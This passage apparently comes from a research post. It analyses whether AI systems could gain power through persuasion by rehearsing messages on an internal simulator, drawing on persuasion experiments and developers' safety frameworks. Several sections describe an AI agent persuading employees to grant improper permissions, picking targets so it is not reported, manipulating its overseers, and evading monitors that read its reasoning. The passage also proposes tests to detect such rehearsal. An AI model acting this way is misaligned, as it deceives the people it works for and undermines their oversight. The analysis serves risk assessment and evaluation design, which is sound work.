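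The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

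This is evidence against the idea that today's models win by reading people unusually well. If they had a powerful internal oracle, we would expect it to help when they were limited to 50 words and had to choose them well. Still, drawing with some of the world's best debaters is a good result. The experiment also didn't test an oracle, because a system that replies in under a second has almost no time to draft and compare alternatives, and nobody asked the slower version to use its 92 seconds per reply that way.

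With a spread of 1 point and a correlation of 0.4, using such a search to pick the best of 1,000 drafts would add 1.3 points, about a tenth of what the AI achieved without it. A conversation offers a new choice at every turn, which could raise the total. But when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used their reward model to choose among 20 replies at every turn in 2025, the strongest models gained only 0.8 points. A much better predictor or a model that drafted more varied replies could increase the gain.

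The advantage also held for a real decision. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text chat. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. (The canvassers normally talk to people face to face, so text put them at a disadvantage.)

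Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. By about 4.5 months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Fading matters a great deal to a party trying to build support over years, but much less to someone seeking a donation, a signature or a permission, which may be impossible to take back.

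### Why persuasion may not bring much power

Even a very persuasive system has to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness does, and that a typical conversation in their experiments lasted 14 minutes, which is hard to get from people who aren't paid. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues estimated that the effects of campaign adverts are about 100 times as large in surveys as in the field. If that held for the extra 1.3 points from a search, the gain in the field would be 0.013 points, or about one voter in 7,700.

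Messages also tend to have similar effects on different people. In the 2025 experiments, personalization added less than half a point. This reduces the value of modeling each voter in detail, but it makes a crude oracle more useful, since a good prediction for a generic reader is good enough for nearly everyone.

If two rival campaigns have equally good oracles, much of the gain cancels out, as it does when both hire better speechwriters. The danger is greater when only one side has the best system, or when both depend on the same supplier. A company that controls the model could make it produce strong arguments for one position and weak ones for the other.

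Distrust offers only limited protection. People have good reason to resist strangers who want something from them, and evolution has probably made most of us fairly good at it. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. In their own experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People may also be less wary of an assistant that has given them good advice every day for a year.

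Perhaps the best objection is that few important decisions depend on one message. A law needs votes in a legislature, and a large payment may need several signatures. Suppose three officials must all approve a request, and each independently has a 30% chance of saying yes. The request then succeeds 2.7% of the time. If better messages raise each chance to 36%, it succeeds 4.7% of the time, which is almost three quarters more often but still means it fails in about 95% of cases.

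Together, these points make it unlikely that an internal oracle about as accurate as today's simulators would let an AI system take control of public opinion. They are less reassuring in cases where one person can do something important alone.

### One official or employee as the target

A single target is harder to predict than an audience, and the digital twins in Peng's project had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people. An AI agent inside a company might have better data, such as years of the person's emails, including replies to similar requests.

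The system may also be able to choose its target. If any of 50 employees could grant a permission, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing to an improper request, asking all of them gives a 39% chance that at least one agrees. Better messages that raise each person's chance to 1.3% would increase this to 48%. In this example, the number of attempts matters more than the quality of the message.

Asking 50 people also makes the system likely to be caught. If each has a 5% chance of reporting the request, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. An internal oracle would be valuable mainly because it lets the system make its failed attempts in private and approach only the most promising person. But if predicted and actual persuadability have a correlation of 0.2, the employee who looks most persuadable out of 50 would on average be only 0.45 standard deviations more persuadable than a typical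 colleague, which is little basis for risking exposure.

In a conversation, a system can use the person's real reactions to correct its predictions. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset. They moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations in which the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, and in 12 of the 46 in which it didn't. The difference is large, but the prompt that included these signals also told the model to work out the person's state and adapt its tone. That instruction alone may have produced some of the effect, and the study had only 24 participants. If the finding holds up, a system talking to one person might gain more from watching their reactions than from simulating them in advance.

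Ordinary security practices already deal with part of this risk. Companies require two people to approve sensitive actions because one employee can be fooled, bribed or tired, and the rule also works against a persuasive AI system. It works less well if the system can talk to both people and knows what each has said.

### Would anyone notice the rehearsal?

The recipient of a message would not notice that an AI system had tested drafts on a simulator, but the company running the system might. A thousand drafts of 150 words come to roughly 200,000 tokens, which would show up in the company's computing bill and, if it keeps them, in its logs. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and a monitor could look there for rejected drafts and predicted reactions. Someone has to do this monitoring, though, and the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced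 the reply.

A system could also persuade well without any rehearsal. When developers train a model on its audience's reactions, as El and Zou did with simulated shoppers and voters, much of the search happens during training, and the finished model writes a more persuasive first draft. A monitor that looks for rehearsal would find nothing, although the developer would have the training records.

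AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for, differ in how they treat persuasion. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, a threshold beyond which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. This level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risk categories. OpenAI dropped the category in the April 2025 version and left the problem to its rules for model behavior, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

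OpenAI's approach makes sense if the main danger is a propagandist with an account, because usage rules can at least slow that person down. It is less suited to an AI agent that manipulates its own overseers, because that agent isn't a customer who can lose access. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation is also about misuse, but testing against it should produce measurements useful in both cases.

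Any such threshold must distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and checking for falsehoods is not enough to do that. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes one definition of AI deception that counts any output that is false or leads to false beliefs, regardless of the system's intentions. A system could use an internal oracle to choose, from 1,000 truthful drafts, the message that best targets the reader's weak spots. That message may contain no falsehood and create no false belief, in which case this definition would not cover it.

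An evaluation of overall persuasiveness, like the contests with debaters, would not detect an internal oracle either, because it can't separate the effect of good predictions from the effect of saying more. A better test would have a model write many messages of equal length, predict people's reactions and choose one. Researchers would then randomly assign people to see either the chosen message or a random one from the same set. The average difference in persuasion between the two groups would measure the gain from the model's predictions. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 5,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.3 points.

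That test measures what a model can do when told to. To find out whether it rehearses unprompted, researchers could give it a persuasive goal without mentioning predicting reactions, and vary how long it may think. If more thinking time makes messages of the same length more persuasive, they could then read the model's reasoning for signs of rehearsal.

If the written reasoning shows nothing, researchers could look inside the model for the features that represent the audience, as Jahanparast and colleagues did for demographic groups, and disrupt those features while the model chooses between drafts. If its choices then match what persuades people less well, the model was probably using the features to choose. Finding the features alone would be weak evidence that the model uses them, because in Robbani's experiments the model represented its audience fairly accurately but barely used that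 representation.
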